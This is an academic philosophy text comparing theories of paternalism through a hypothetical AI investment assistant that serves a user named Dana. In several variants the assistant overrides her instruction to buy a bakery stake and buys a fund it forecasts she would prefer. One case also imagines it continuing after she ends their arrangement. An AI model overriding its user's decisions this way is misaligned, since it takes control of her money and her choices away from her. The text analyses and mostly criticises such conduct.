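Every case meets the aim and subject clauses, because the assistant always means to affect Dana's investments, and those are hers to control. Whether the assistant acts paternalistically therefore depends on the substitution and superiority clauses.

In Variant A, the superiority clause may well hold, since the assistant thinks its forecast is better than Dana's plan. But the substitution clause doesn't hold, because Dana hears the warning and her instruction stands. Variant A therefore isn't paternalistic. Tsai's exception would apply in a different case, for example if the assistant sent a verdict on the bakery as soon as her brother's email arrived because it doubted that she could think the proposal through.

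Variant B meets every clause. Dana had decided, and the assistant replaced her decision with its own because it expected to do better. Her being able to reverse the purchase for free affects how much harm it does, but doesn't make the decision hers. The assistant might object that it relied on the judgment Dana would make with more information and reflection, but she hasn't made that judgment. The assistant judged what hers would be and acted on that instead of the decision she had actually made.

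Whether Variant C is paternalistic depends on why the assistant acted. If Dana lets it invest spare cash, and it buys the fund because the money is sitting idle, it hasn't replaced her judgment and need not think she would have chosen worse. The Friday purchase satisfies both clauses because the assistant makes it to preempt a bad decision. Begon notes that this kind of paternalism doesn't require acting against someone's will. If the assistant had bought the *bakery* stake on Friday in case Dana lost her nerve, it would have taken over her decision even if she would have made the same choice.

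Variant E exposes a gap in Shiffrin's four clauses, which don't mention consent. The natural fix is to read consent into the substitution clause. Someone who decides under Dana's authorization is carrying out her decision about who should decide, much as a lawyer does on matters a client has handed over. Cholbi treats only unauthorized intercession in a person's will as paternalistic. So if the authorization was still in force when Dana asked for the bakery stake, and she meant it to cover requests like that one, E isn't paternalistic. If her request withdrew the authorization, E differs from B only in that she had once given it.

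Variant D is the hardest case. The assistant buys what Dana asked for, so it is odd to say that its judgment replaced hers. Yet the assistant still made the decision, because her instruction only changed its forecast. Shiffrin's term "substitution" covers this case if it refers to whose judgment settles the matter, but not if it requires an outcome the person didn't choose. Her examples don't show which she means. Daniel Groll's later account addresses the difference directly, since it concerns whether someone treats another's will as final.

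## Quong: acting on a low estimate of someone's ability

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong agrees with Shiffrin that paternalism depends on motive and need not restrict anyone's liberty. But he focuses on what the paternalist thought of the other person's ability, rather than on who took over whose decision, as Shiffrin does.

Quong developed this account in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), which argues that a state should not promote some ways of life because it considers them more worthwhile than others. His opponents, the liberal perfectionists, think it may, as long as it doesn't force anyone. Joseph Raz, the best known of them, would let the state subsidize valuable pursuits but use coercion only to prevent harm. If paternalism required coercion, these subsidies would not count as paternalistic.

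### Why subsidize the opera?

Quong first tries to show that Raz can't separate subsidies from coercion. *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (Colburn 2012) describes Quong's dilemma. An understanding of autonomy strict enough to rule out all coercion for people's own good will probably rule out subsidies too, but one loose enough to permit subsidies no longer gives us a general objection to coercion.

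Quong's case against subsidies starts with the source of the money. Suppose the state takes £20 from each citizen and gives each of them £20 off an opera ticket. Quong thinks they would prefer to keep the £20, since they could then spend it on the opera or on anything else. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, points out that this assumes the citizens were entitled to the money. Raz thinks we owe each other the conditions for an autonomous life, including a decent range of valuable options. If the opera would close without the subsidy and leave people with too few such options, the citizens may owe the £20.

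This reply works only if the options would disappear without the state's help, so Quong asks why they would. He assumes that everyone has a fair share of income and can afford a ticket, and asks why people don't go to the opera if it is so good for them. A perfectionist might answer that they fail to see its value, or that they see it but lack the willpower to go. Either answer implies that citizens will waste their money unless the state steers them. Quong concludes that the subsidy is paternalistic, even though it forbids nothing.

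Quong allows an exception for public goods. Even perfectly rational people will spend too little on these, because they benefit whether or not they pay. He thinks the exception rarely applies, because galleries and theaters can sell tickets. His critics think it applies more often. Billingham cites Matthew Kramer's example of a free festival meant to create fellowship among citizens. That fellowship would be lost if they came as paying customers. Billingham adds that a wide range of options may itself be a public good, since everyone can choose sensibly and still end up with too little variety. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, describes a government that builds a road to a remote landscape because hardly anyone can get there. People who use the road may learn to love natural beauty, but the officials need not think anyone was incapable of it before.

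These examples reduce the number of policies that Quong can call paternalistic. They don't count against his definition, because each policy falls outside it for the reason he would give: nobody acted on a low opinion of the citizens.

### The definition

Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, quotes both parts of the definition. A acts paternalistically toward B when:

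1. A tries to improve B's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values in some decision or situation that B faces;
2. A does this because of a negative judgment about B's ability, "assuming B has the relevant information", to decide correctly or to handle the situation in a way that serves B's good.

The clause about information excludes people who just haven't been told something. In one of Mill's examples, a man is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is rotten. A passer-by who stops him may think him perfectly able to look after himself once he knows. According to Begon, Quong holds that blameless ignorance doesn't support a negative judgment. She presumes that blameworthy ignorance could. If the man had walked past three warning signs, the passer-by might reasonably doubt his ability to look after himself.

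Quong's definition requires a negative judgment about the other person's ability, whereas Shiffrin's paternalist thinks that her own judgment or agency is superior. In Quong's words, the paternalist believes that the other person "lacks the necessary level of rationality, or willpower, or emotion management", and a person can lack that level even if no one else has more. In one of Quong's examples, which Billingham retells, a woman expects her boyfriend to watch football instead of finishing a conference paper, so she offers to take him to his favorite restaurant if he finishes it that day. She may know that she is just as easily distracted as he is, but she only has to believe that his willpower will fail him today.

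Shiffrin could reply that the woman still thinks she is better placed than he is to get the paper finished. That is probably true, but it stretches the idea of superiority. Quong's wording describes the case more directly.

### Free and equal

Quong thinks paternalism is presumptively wrong, but he rejects two familiar explanations of why. The first is that adults are the best judges of their own good, which is often false. The second is that autonomy matters more than welfare. As Sládeček explains, Quong objects that the second explanation would permit paternalism that protects people's capacity for autonomy, and relies on an ideal that some reasonable people reject, such as those who prefer life in a monastery.

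Quong bases his own explanation on the political philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens are free and equal because they have two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what makes a life good. Quong argues that a paternalist treats someone as lacking the second power, and so denies their standing as a free and equal citizen.

The argument comes in two forms. In the non-comparative form, treating an adult as unable to pursue their own good, even temporarily, demeans them regardless of what the paternalist thinks of himself. In the comparative form, the paternalist places himself above the other person because he thinks they lack the judgment or willpower to choose well but has no such doubts about himself. Quong says this happens "frequently", but a woman who knows that she too would have watched the football commits only the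 non-comparative wrong.

Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, sets out the argument in numbered steps:

1. A paternalist makes a negative judgment about someone's rationality, emotion management or willpower.
2. Anyone who makes such a judgment denies that the other person has equal moral status, or diminishes that person's moral status, or both.
3. It is wrong to do either.
4. So paternalism is presumptively wrong.

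Turner accepts the first step, grants the third for the sake of argument and rejects the second, because equal moral status has never required equal ability. Someone who is hopeless with money deserves as much moral consideration as an accountant, so noticing their lack of ability doesn't deny their equality. Turner also finds it hard to believe that equality could require us to treat people *as if* they were equally capable, when they obviously aren't. If it did, a paternalist could give up that conception of equality and say that we should treat people as having the abilities they really have.

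Quong's best reply, as Sládeček reconstructs it, is that having the second moral power means meeting a threshold. Adults differ in how well they run their lives, but we should treat all of them as above the threshold, and a policy that treats some as below it gets their standing wrong. This reply doesn't require pretending that adults are equally skilled, but it makes the second step harder to defend, because few paternalists treat anyone as below the threshold. A state that fines people for not wearing seat belts still lets them vote, marry and take out mortgages, so it seems to regard them as capable adults who sometimes forget their seat belts.

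Quong also challenges his critics to show that paternalistic policies pose "no threat at all" to citizens' moral status, and Turner accepts. An official's low opinion can't reduce anyone's moral status, but it can reduce their social status, meaning how other people see them and how they come to see themselves. Turner suspects that this is the worry behind the word "threat". Suppose a government gives poor families a payment card that works only for approved groceries. Their neighbors may start to think of them as people who can't be trusted in a supermarket. This is a real harm, and Turner thinks it could justify a presumption against paternalism in some societies. But it depends on attitudes that can change. It also can't explain much of what is wrong with paternalism that nobody else hears about, as when only Dana and her assistant know that the assistant bought the fund.

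The comparative form faces a further difficulty when the paternalist isn't a person. Turner distinguishes between thinking "I can choose better for you than you can" and thinking "I run my life better than you run yours." Only the second places one person above another in the way Quong describes, and a state can't make that comparison because it has no life of its own to run. Officials can, but they may also count themselves among the people who need the rule. Dana's assistant is like the state here, since it has no savings of its own to manage.

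### Justified beliefs and ordinary mistakes

In an example of Fox's, Angus is trying to quit smoking. His brother Malcolm knows that Angus has failed before and that the first week is the hardest, so every morning he buys up Angus's favorite brand in all the local shops. Malcolm has good evidence for his low opinion of his brother's willpower. Several philosophers, including David Enoch, object that acting on a justified belief can't be wrong merely because of the belief's content. Fox adds that nobody has a moral right to a good opinion of their abilities. Someone who denies that Serena Williams is a great tennis player, for example, is mistaken but doesn't wrong her.

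Quong doesn't have to deny that Malcolm's belief is justified. He accepts that a negative judgment can be correct, and that it can even justify a paternalistic policy overall. He objects to how the paternalist treats the other person, and he thinks this objection still counts even when the benefits outweigh it. Similarly, a polling clerk may have excellent grounds for thinking that a voter understands nothing about the issues, but would still wrong the voter by withholding the ballot.

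This answers the objection well, but it takes Quong closer to Shiffrin than he might like. The clerk wrongs the voter because the vote was the voter's to cast. If Malcolm wrongs Angus, that is presumably also because quitting was Angus's to manage. Malcolm's low opinion of Angus would then explain why he stepped in, but not why it was wrong to do so.

Turner also objects that someone can make an error without lacking an ability. He quotes Peter de Marneffe, who observes that errors of practical judgment are normal, so thinking that someone is wrong about what is best for him implies only that he is imperfectly rational, like everyone else. Kramer makes a related point about subsidies, which he thinks respond to people's dispositions, not their capacities. A shopkeeper who lowers a price also predicts what customers will do, and nobody thinks she doubts their ability to reason.

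Billingham defends Quong by saying that "capacity" in Quong's definition means roughly what Kramer means by "disposition". The boyfriend could finish his paper, and the dinner offer works only because he can respond to reasons. His girlfriend still makes a negative judgment about what he will do if left alone, and acts on it for his benefit. The shopkeeper, by contrast, sets prices for her own benefit. This reading saves the definition but undermines the moral-status argument. If "lacking the ability" means only "likely to choose worse on a particular occasion", it is true of everyone at some time, so saying it about someone hardly lowers their moral status.

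### Whether the argument condemns the right things

Birks (2014), in *Moral Status and the Wrongness of Paternalism*, argues that the moral-status argument is both too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because it can't explain what is wrong with strong paternalism, which usually means imposing ends that a person doesn't share. An official could admire how rationally a monk pursues the monastic life and still want to force him to leave it. Quong could reply that the official must doubt the monk's ability to revise his view of the good. But the monk's main complaint would surely be that the official had no business choosing his ends for him, even if the official respected his reasoning.

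Quong's argument is too broad because it can't explain why some paternalistic acts are worse than others. Sládeček reports two of Birks's cases. In one, someone stops a man from spending his days counting blades of grass. In the other, someone stops him from taking pills that would make him better at counting grass but could kill him. Both acts rest on a low view of his judgment, yet the first seems much more objectionable. Quong can reply that the wrong is the same in both cases and that saving a life outweighs it in the second. This explains why we might allow the second act and forbid the first, but not why the man who loses his harmless hobby seems to have suffered a greater insult.

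Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that Quong's account makes impossible demands on us if paternalistic acts are wrong on their face and we are obliged to make wrongdoing rarer. People who live together constantly remind, coax and reward each other because they expect each other to slip up, and much of this fits Quong's definition, so reducing it would take a lot of work.

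Quong's best reply is that if paternalism is presumptively wrong, I have a reason not to treat my friends paternalistically, but it doesn't follow that I have a duty to prevent other people's dinner offers. He can add that a presumption can be easy to rebut. How much this helps depends on what he means by "presumptively." As Turner notes, Quong says he is defending only the claim that paternalism is wrong on its face, so the dinner offer could turn out to be entirely innocent. But he often writes as though some wrong remains even when paternalism is justified, and on that reading, ordinary family life contains a great deal of minor wrongdoing.

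### What Quong requires and Shiffrin does not

Unlike Shiffrin, Quong keeps the benevolence condition, and he means it to exclude her case of the interrupted conference question from paternalism. Fox doubts that it does, because the person interrupted also wants the question answered, so the interrupter advances one of that person's interests. Fox would require a paternalist to act for the other person's own sake, which the interrupter need not do.

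Quong's account requires less than Shiffrin's in other respects. Shiffrin's paternalist has to substitute her own judgment or agency for someone else's. Quong's can leave the decision with that person and only make one option more attractive, as the opera subsidy and the dinner offer do. Quong can also decide whether an act is paternalistic without first settling what lies in anyone's sphere of legitimate agency, although the polling clerk example suggests he may need to settle this to explain why the act is wrong.

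But Quong also requires a doubt about the person's ability, beyond the belief that she lacks information, and Shiffrin doesn't. Suppose the assistant overrides Dana's instruction because it has read the bakery's accounts and she hasn't. It replaces her judgment with its own, which is enough for paternalism on Shiffrin's account. It may not be enough on Quong's, because the assistant may believe only that Dana hasn't seen the accounts, without doubting her ability.

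## Groll and Parry: doing what people want without treating their will as final

In Variant D, the assistant gives Dana exactly what she asked for, so it is hard to say that the assistant has replaced her judgment. But she may still have a complaint. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) argues that we can disrespect a person's will even when we do what he wants, and do it because he wants it. Groll doesn't mind if others call this disrespect and keep the word "paternalism" for something else.

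### Paying off a friend's debts

Many definitions of paternalism require the paternalist to act against the other person's will, and Groll offers two cases against them. In the first, Sabina secretly pays down her friend Ernest's debts. Ernest would be very upset to find out, but it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, so she isn't acting against any wish he has. She seems paternalistic anyway, especially if she works to keep him from finding out. A defender of the definition could appeal to what Ernest would want if he thought about it, and Groll doesn't claim to have ruled out this reply.

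In the second case, Ernest desperately wants Sabina's help but hasn't gotten around to asking. She pays without considering what he wants. If Ernest wants her to pay only with his permission, she has still gone against his will, so Groll adds that he is embarrassed and would like her to make the problem go away without consulting him. Now she does exactly what he wants, but only by luck. She probably doesn't wrong this Ernest, and Groll allows that she may show only a paternalistic attitude. But the case shows that the definitions leave out whether Ernest's wishes had anything to do with her decision.

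### Bob, Carl and the feeding tube

Bob has had a stroke, and his doctor tells him that he needs surgery to place a feeding tube, or he will die. He understands that the surgery has small risks and large benefits, but he refuses because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Bob is competent, so the doctor should not operate, though she may try to change his mind. If she operates anyway, she is clearly being paternalistic, even if she first gave his refusal a lot of weight.

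Carl needs the same tube and refuses just as firmly. But he is confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and doesn't understand the risks and benefits. He has never been competent to make such decisions, so a surrogate decides for him. Suppose the surrogate decides against the tube because Carl so clearly doesn't want it, and that outweighs all the reasons for it.

Bob's doctor and Carl's surrogate would both say they held back because the patient didn't want the tube. Groll thinks this explanation hides an important difference. Bob's will is *structurally decisive*, meaning that it settles the matter by excluding considerations about what would be good for him. Carl's will is *substantially decisive*, meaning that it is one consideration about his good among others and happens to outweigh the rest.

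Carl's wishes can affect what is good for him in two ways. Forcing treatment on him might cause so much distress that he would be better off without it, especially if the treatment needed his continuing cooperation, as dialysis does. Groll also suggests that shaping one's own life can be part of a good life even for someone who isn't competent to make medical decisions. In both cases, the surrogate is asking only what is good for Carl.

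The idea of excluding considerations comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. An ordinary reason counts for or against doing something, while an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on some of those ordinary reasons. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, retells Raz's example of Ann, a banker who must decide on a deal at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on her own assessment of the deal, even though it doesn't make the deal any worse. Similarly, Bob's refusal bars his doctor from operating on the grounds that the tube would be good for him, even though it would still be just as good for him.

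Groll also compares demands with claims about what is true. A claim has less weight the more evidence there is against it, and if I know it is false, your making it gives me no reason to believe it. But your demand can still give me a reason to comply when I know that complying will do no good, and an authoritative demand keeps its force even if complying would be a bad idea.

Groll then changes Bob's case. The doctor now decides against surgery because Bob doesn't want it, but she reasons the way Carl's surrogate did. She counts Bob's wish as part of his good, concludes that it makes surgery the worse choice for him, and tells him, "I have decided that you should not have surgery." Groll imagines Bob replying, "It was not your decision to make!" Groll draws his criterion from this case: someone who acts for another person's good is being paternalistic unless she lets that person's will settle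 the matter, in the structural sense.

Bob avoids the surgery either way, but whether the doctor honors his refusal now depends on her estimate of what is good for him. If the tube had offered slightly more benefit, or if he had minded surgery slightly less, she would have operated. Groll's complaint would hold even if the result had never been in doubt, because the doctor gave Bob's will the wrong role in her thinking.

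### Surrogates, gifts and two employers

Carl's surrogate is paternalistic by this criterion. Groll accepts this because he thinks deciding for someone solely for their own good is inherently paternalistic. But the surrogate doesn't disrespect Carl, because Carl's will isn't the kind that ought to settle the matter.

Gifts are a harder case, since people often buy presents purely to please a friend who never asked for any. Groll answers that giving presents depends on the friend's tacit permission, which she withdraws if, for example, the giver insists on choosing things she hates. A considerate giver therefore still treats the friend's will as decisive.

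Since some paternalism is permissible, Groll needs to explain when it is wrong. One possible explanation is that paternalism is wrong when the other person has the authority to decide. Groll tests this with two employers. Eleanor bans trans fats from the company cafeteria for her employees' own good, after they unanimously opposed the ban in a survey. Zella's employees petition for the same ban, and she enacts it because she agrees that it would be good for them, but she doesn't think she needs their permission. Neither employer treats the employees' will as structurally decisive, so if competent people have authority over their own good, both act wrongly. Yet only Eleanor seems to. Groll's preferred explanation for the difference is that Eleanor acts partly because she expects her employees to exercise poor judgment, and Zella doesn't.

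This brings Groll close to Quong and invites the same objection, that Eleanor's low opinion might be justified. In 2012 Groll called this a hard question and left it open. In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) largely abandons the appeal to insulting motives and argues instead that competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, unless they authorize someone else. Suppose Fatima can only get to a dangerously loud concert in Rob's car, and Rob hides his own keys to protect her hearing. He doesn't violate her property rights, but on Groll's view he violates this right.

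Groll again relies on implicit permission to allow for ordinary kindness. Romantic partners give each other some leeway to look after one another, and students authorize a professor to structure a course partly for their benefit. Sheintul objects that this doesn't cover the book Amy gives her co-worker Sam for his birthday. Sam has never given Amy permission to act for his good, and being colleagues hardly counts as permission, yet she owes him no apology for the present. Groll can say that we normally presume such permission, but presuming it more readily weakens the protection the right provides.

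### Enoch and Parry on using someone's good

David Enoch (2016) explains how acting on a low opinion of someone can be wrong even when the opinion is correct. As Begon reports, Enoch thinks that whether someone will choose badly is a factual question, so we don't wrong people by believing what the evidence supports. The mistake is giving that belief weight in deciding how to act, because the person's autonomy provides an exclusionary reason not to. Enoch applies this to Quong's case of the refused loan. You do nothing wrong by believing that the borrower will spend the money on drugs, but if you refuse for that reason, he can ask why that is your business. This reasoning fits the case of Malcolm, who bought up all the cigarettes near his brother Angus. Malcolm may believe that Angus will give in, but he shouldn't act on that belief for Angus's good.

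Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE), compares a person's good to her body and property. According to LSE's summary of *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), he holds that competent people have a right to control how others use their good. Van Oosterum, explaining an earlier version of the idea, says that to use someone's good is to justify an action by saying that it would benefit her. On Parry's view, anyone who tries to benefit a competent person without adequately consulting her will is trespassing on something she has a right to control.

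In *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, a talk on the same paper, Parry (2024) described the right in terms of refusal: once we reject a benefit, others may not justify what they do by appealing to it. The two formulations seem to differ in Sabina's case, because Ernest never rejected her help but she didn't consult him.

Van Oosterum points out that Enoch and Groll restrict the reasons that may motivate us, while Parry restricts the reasons that can justify what we do. Suppose Angus has told Malcolm not to interfere with his smoking, and Malcolm buys up the cigarettes purely because he hates the smell. Malcolm isn't acting for Angus's good, so he doesn't do what Enoch objects to. But on Parry's account, Malcolm still can't justify buying them by saying that it was good for Angus.

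Van Oosterum finds the comparison with property mysterious. Facts about my well-being are about me, but it is unclear how the reasons they provide could belong to me. Parry may not need them to, because people can have rights over how others use a fact without owning it. For example, a patient doesn't own the fact that he has diabetes, but he can forbid his doctor to tell his employer about it.

### Whether these accounts forbid too much

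Most philosophers think that paternalism is only *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a reason against it but other reasons can outweigh that one. Van Oosterum argues that exclusionary accounts can't accommodate this view. His main case, adapted from Richard Arneson, is about Tom, a competent adult who wants to end his life over a disappointment such as failing to get a job. Tom knows that he will probably change his mind, but he has no interest in doing so now, and his friends can't talk him out of it. Van Oosterum thinks it would be right to stop him.

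If Tom can exclude his own well-being as a justification, as Parry's account seems to allow, it is hard to see what could justify stopping him. Stopping him for another reason, such as his parents' grief, would not be paternalistic. A defender might say that stopping Tom wrongs him but is still right, just as it can be right to break a promise to a friend in order to help someone hit by a car. Van Oosterum replies that wronging Tom needs a justification, and that the only paternalistic one is his well-being, which he has excluded.

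Enoch and Groll face a similar problem. An exclusionary reason normally takes priority over the reasons it excludes, however strong they are. So if Tom's autonomy excludes acting for his good, it is wrong to stop him for his own good, no matter how much he stands to lose. If his good can outweigh his autonomy, then his autonomy is just another reason to be weighed, and calling it exclusionary adds nothing. Enoch and Groll could say that autonomy excludes only some considerations of well-being, but van Oosterum thinks any line they draw will be arbitrary. If they make an exception for death, for instance, they need to explain why they don't make one for excruciating pain.

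He would rather weigh the reasons directly. The amount of well-being at stake strengthens the case for stopping Tom, and the case against stopping him is weaker because the choice matters little to him.

Parry suggested replying to van Oosterum by treating the use of someone's good against their will as a kind of trespass, without claiming that their good stops counting. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard is trespassing, but she is right to do it. Van Oosterum doubts that this version would be distinctive, since it no longer excludes anything. That seems a minor loss, because the version would still identify what Tom could complain about. Groll can reply similarly, since his 2018 account doesn't claim that the right over one's own good is absolute.

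A defender of exclusion can point out that promises have vague limits too. If you promise to help a friend move, you shouldn't weigh the promise against the pleasure of staying in bed, but you should break it if your child becomes seriously ill, and nobody can say exactly how ill. The limit in Tom's case can't depend on the amount of harm alone, though, because Bob will also die without the feeding tube. A better limit separates Bob's considered decision about his own treatment from a wish that Tom himself expects to disown. This is still vague, but nobody has to decide how much well-being is enough to override a competent person.

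Van Oosterum's own approach has more trouble with the doctor who says "I have decided." She weighed Bob's autonomy against his health and got the right answer, which seems to be all the approach requires. Van Oosterum acknowledges the worry that the weighing itself may be none of her business, and answers that this depends on how valuable that exercise of autonomy is. But then the doctor has to judge how valuable Bob's refusal is, and Bob can object that this judgment wasn't hers to make either.

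### When Dana gets the bakery stake

The assistant in Variant D is in much the same position as Bob's doctor. Dana's instruction tipped its estimate toward the bakery but didn't settle the matter, since the assistant would have bought the fund if it had initially been more confident. By Groll's criterion this is paternalistic, even though Dana got what she asked for. Variant A isn't, because once the assistant has warned her, her instruction settles the matter.

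In one respect, the assistant gives Dana's will less standing than the doctor gives Bob's. The doctor thinks getting his way is itself good for Bob, so his wish counts for something no matter what else she learns. The assistant treated Dana's demand as a claim about what she would prefer, as some formal models of AI assistance do. It used that claim only as evidence, so if it had already known everything that led her to choose the bakery, her instruction would have had no effect on what it bought.

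It also matters whether the objection to paternalism concerns motives or justifications. For Enoch, the assistant's mistake would be to let its assessment of Dana's choice influence what it does. On a view like Parry's, the purchase is easier to defend, because Dana told the assistant to buy the stake, and that is a good justification that doesn't appeal to her own good. It holds even though the assistant acted for a different reason. Dana's complaint would then be about the arrangement as a whole, in which she thinks she can give the assistant orders but can only change its estimate.

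### Consent now and consent in advance

Consent can remove the charge of paternalism because it is an exercise of the person's will. If Ernest asks Sabina to pay off his debts in whatever order she thinks best, she will make many decisions for his good, but she will make them because he chose to let her decide. Munch and Midtgaard (2026), in *How Relationships Mitigate Paternalistic Complaints (When They Do)*, similarly argue that acting on someone's consent doesn't affront her autonomy, because her will guides the act. Consent that a person would have given but didn't can't have this effect, because she hasn't decided anything.

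Implied permission is less reliable. Munch and Midtgaard describe Marc, who hides the bottle opener because his partner, Sarah, drinks too much. If Sarah knows that she needs his help, hiding it hardly seems paternalistic. If she doesn't see the problem and would resist, Munch and Midtgaard think the couple's commitment to each other may still permit Marc to hide it, but some of the paternalism remains. Marc also has to be right about what that commitment covers, not just sincerely believe that Sarah has given him this role.

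People can usually withdraw their consent. A Ulysses arrangement tries to prevent this by letting an earlier decision override later wishes. When Ulysses begs his sailors to untie him, they respect his will by refusing, because he had ordered them to ignore his pleas. If a softhearted sailor untied him for his own good, the sailor would be acting paternalistically.

There is a strong case for following Ulysses's earlier decision because the Sirens' song has taken away his ability to decide. Groll says something similar about advance directives, in which competent patients state what they would want if they lost that ability. If Carl had once been competent and left such instructions, his surrogate would have to treat them much as the doctor treats Bob's refusal. Groll doesn't address what to do when an incompetent patient's current wishes conflict with earlier ones.

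In Variant E, however, Dana is competent both when she authorizes the assistant to act on its estimate and when she asks for the bakery stake. Odysseus told his sailors exactly when to ignore him, and Dana could do something similar, for example by telling the assistant to wait a week before sending money to any relative, whatever she says in the meantime. If it then held back the £10,000 for a week, it would be carrying out her decision.

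A general authorization to act on what she would prefer on reflection doesn't specify such an occasion. The natural reading is that it covers matters Dana hasn't decided and her direct instructions take precedence. If the assistant is unsure, it can ask her. Buying the fund avoids the charge of paternalism only if she made clear that the authorization applied to instructions like this one and hasn't withdrawn it.

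The assistant can't use its forecast of what Dana would want to decide whether she has ended their arrangement. Suppose she says the arrangement is over, but the assistant carries on because it predicts that on reflection she would want it to continue. It is then treating even her attempt to end the arrangement as just more evidence of what she would want, and she has no way left to give it an order.

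## The view that serving idealized preferences respects the person

Groll's criterion assumes that Dana expresses her will when she tells the assistant to buy the bakery stake. A defender of the assistant can deny this. Mill thought that stopping the man at the rotten bridge, when there is no time to warn him, doesn't really infringe his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. Stepping onto the bridge would be a mistake about how to get what he wants. If Dana's instruction was a similar mistake, an assistant that buys the fund carries out her judgment without imposing its own view of how she should live, much as a secretary does when correcting a wrong date in a letter.

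### What a person would choose without the mistake

Thaler and Sunstein's aim of making people better off "as judged by themselves" is the best-known version of this idea, but it doesn't specify which of a person's judgments counts. Grill points to a passage in *Nudge* about decisions that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. That sounds like an idealized preference, though elsewhere they seem to mean preferences that people already have. The difference is small when someone wants the cheapest insurance plan and can't find it, but larger when the judgment is one that nobody has ever made, because nobody has unlimited cognitive abilities. The philosopher Sarah Conly uses a similar appeal to where people want to end up to defend coercive paternalism, so the idea isn't limited to gentle methods.

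The philosophers John Hodson and Donald VanDeVeer take a more cautious approach. As Grill describes their view, we should respect a person's choice unless it is impaired, and only then treat her as she would prefer if she were better informed and more rational. The assistant would then have to show that Dana's choice was impaired before replacing it. That would be easy if she had sent the instruction while drunk. But if her choice is impaired just because she hasn't read the bakery's accounts, nearly everyone's choices are impaired nearly all the time.

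Grill also asks why unimpaired choices deserve respect on this approach. If they deserve it only because they match informed preferences, the choices themselves don't matter, and the approach is less cautious than it looks.

### Hypothetical consent

Another version appeals to consent. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, which doctors normally may not give without consent. She can't consent, but she would if she were awake, and many people think this is enough. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends the idea against two objections but limits what it can justify.

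One objection is that consent is a power, and powers have no effect until someone uses them. If I haven't agreed to let you use my property, it doesn't seem to help that I would have agreed. Enoch compares this to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances.

The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work. Applied to the patient, the argument runs:

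1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 but rejects step 5. Several physical structures might make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist can explain its effects by citing its solubility without caring which structure it has. Similarly, the patient might have consented out of fear of death, love of life or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor needn't care which. This reply works less well when the condition is "if she were rational" and being rational means responding to good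 reasons, because then we are already judging her reasons.

The forecast about Dana includes both kinds of condition. "If she had read the accounts" is like "if she were awake," while "if she had reflected properly" is closer to "if she were rational" and leaves more room for the assistant's own opinion about where proper reflection leads.

To answer the objection about unused powers, Enoch asks why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purposes. He finds that actual consent serves two. One is *nonalienation*, which means that a person's life follows her own deep commitments. The other is *sovereignty*, which means that she has the last word on certain matters.

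Enoch's medical cases illustrate nonalienation. A Christian Scientist would refuse a transfusion because of a faith that is central to who she is. Another patient would refuse because of a fear of needles that he wishes he didn't have. If both are unconscious, Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the anxious patient, but that treating the Christian Scientist is still a kind of assault on her self. Later gratitude doesn't explain the difference, since she might also be glad afterwards that she survived. So the useful question is what people would accept under conditions that bring out the desires they identify with and filter out those they disown.

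Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a case in which his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but once he insists, the decision is his, regardless of what he would have decided under other conditions. This is close to Groll's idea of a structurally decisive will. Even sovereignty may allow some correction, as when a composer seems to have written a wrong note by accident. But if she insists that the note is right, nobody can change it and still respect her sovereignty.

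Enoch (2020) draws the same distinction in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* when discussing consent and adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options.

Suppose Dana has long wanted to break her habit of giving in to her brother. The fund might then fit her deep commitments better than her own instruction did, so the assistant could answer a complaint about alienation. It still couldn't answer a complaint about sovereignty, because the money was hers, she had decided on the bakery, and she meant to ask for it.

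In Variant C, Dana hasn't decided anything, so the case for relying on hypothetical consent is stronger. But unlike the unconscious patient, she can answer a message. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's case of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. On reflection, Dana could likewise prefer the fund and still want the assistant to check with her first. An assistant that took her idealized preferences seriously would have to consider who she would want to make the decision, as well as what she would want to buy.

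### Berlin on the "real" self

Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, traced how appeals to people's "real" wishes can become an excuse for ignoring the wishes they have. The argument begins with the reasonable idea that being free means being one's own master. Because people struggle against their impulses, it is natural to think that a rational or "real" self should govern the rest. But others may then claim to know what this self wants, even when the person knows nothing about it. Some go further and identify this self with a church, a nation or a state. Rulers can then bully people while claiming to set them free.

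Berlin objected to the claim that people aren't overridden when others act for their good, because they have already willed it without knowing. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if they were different with what they actually choose. He didn't object to every case of overriding people for their own good, and allowed that it may sometimes benefit them.

Variant B has a problem even if investment software doesn't lead to tyranny. The forecast supports only the claim that Dana would choose the fund if she knew more and thought longer. That could be true even if the assistant overruled her when she chose the bakery. To show that it didn't overrule her, the assistant has to show that she already wants the fund. Mill can say this kind of thing about the man on the bridge, who does want to stay out of the river. Whether anyone can say it about Dana depends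 on what she wants now.

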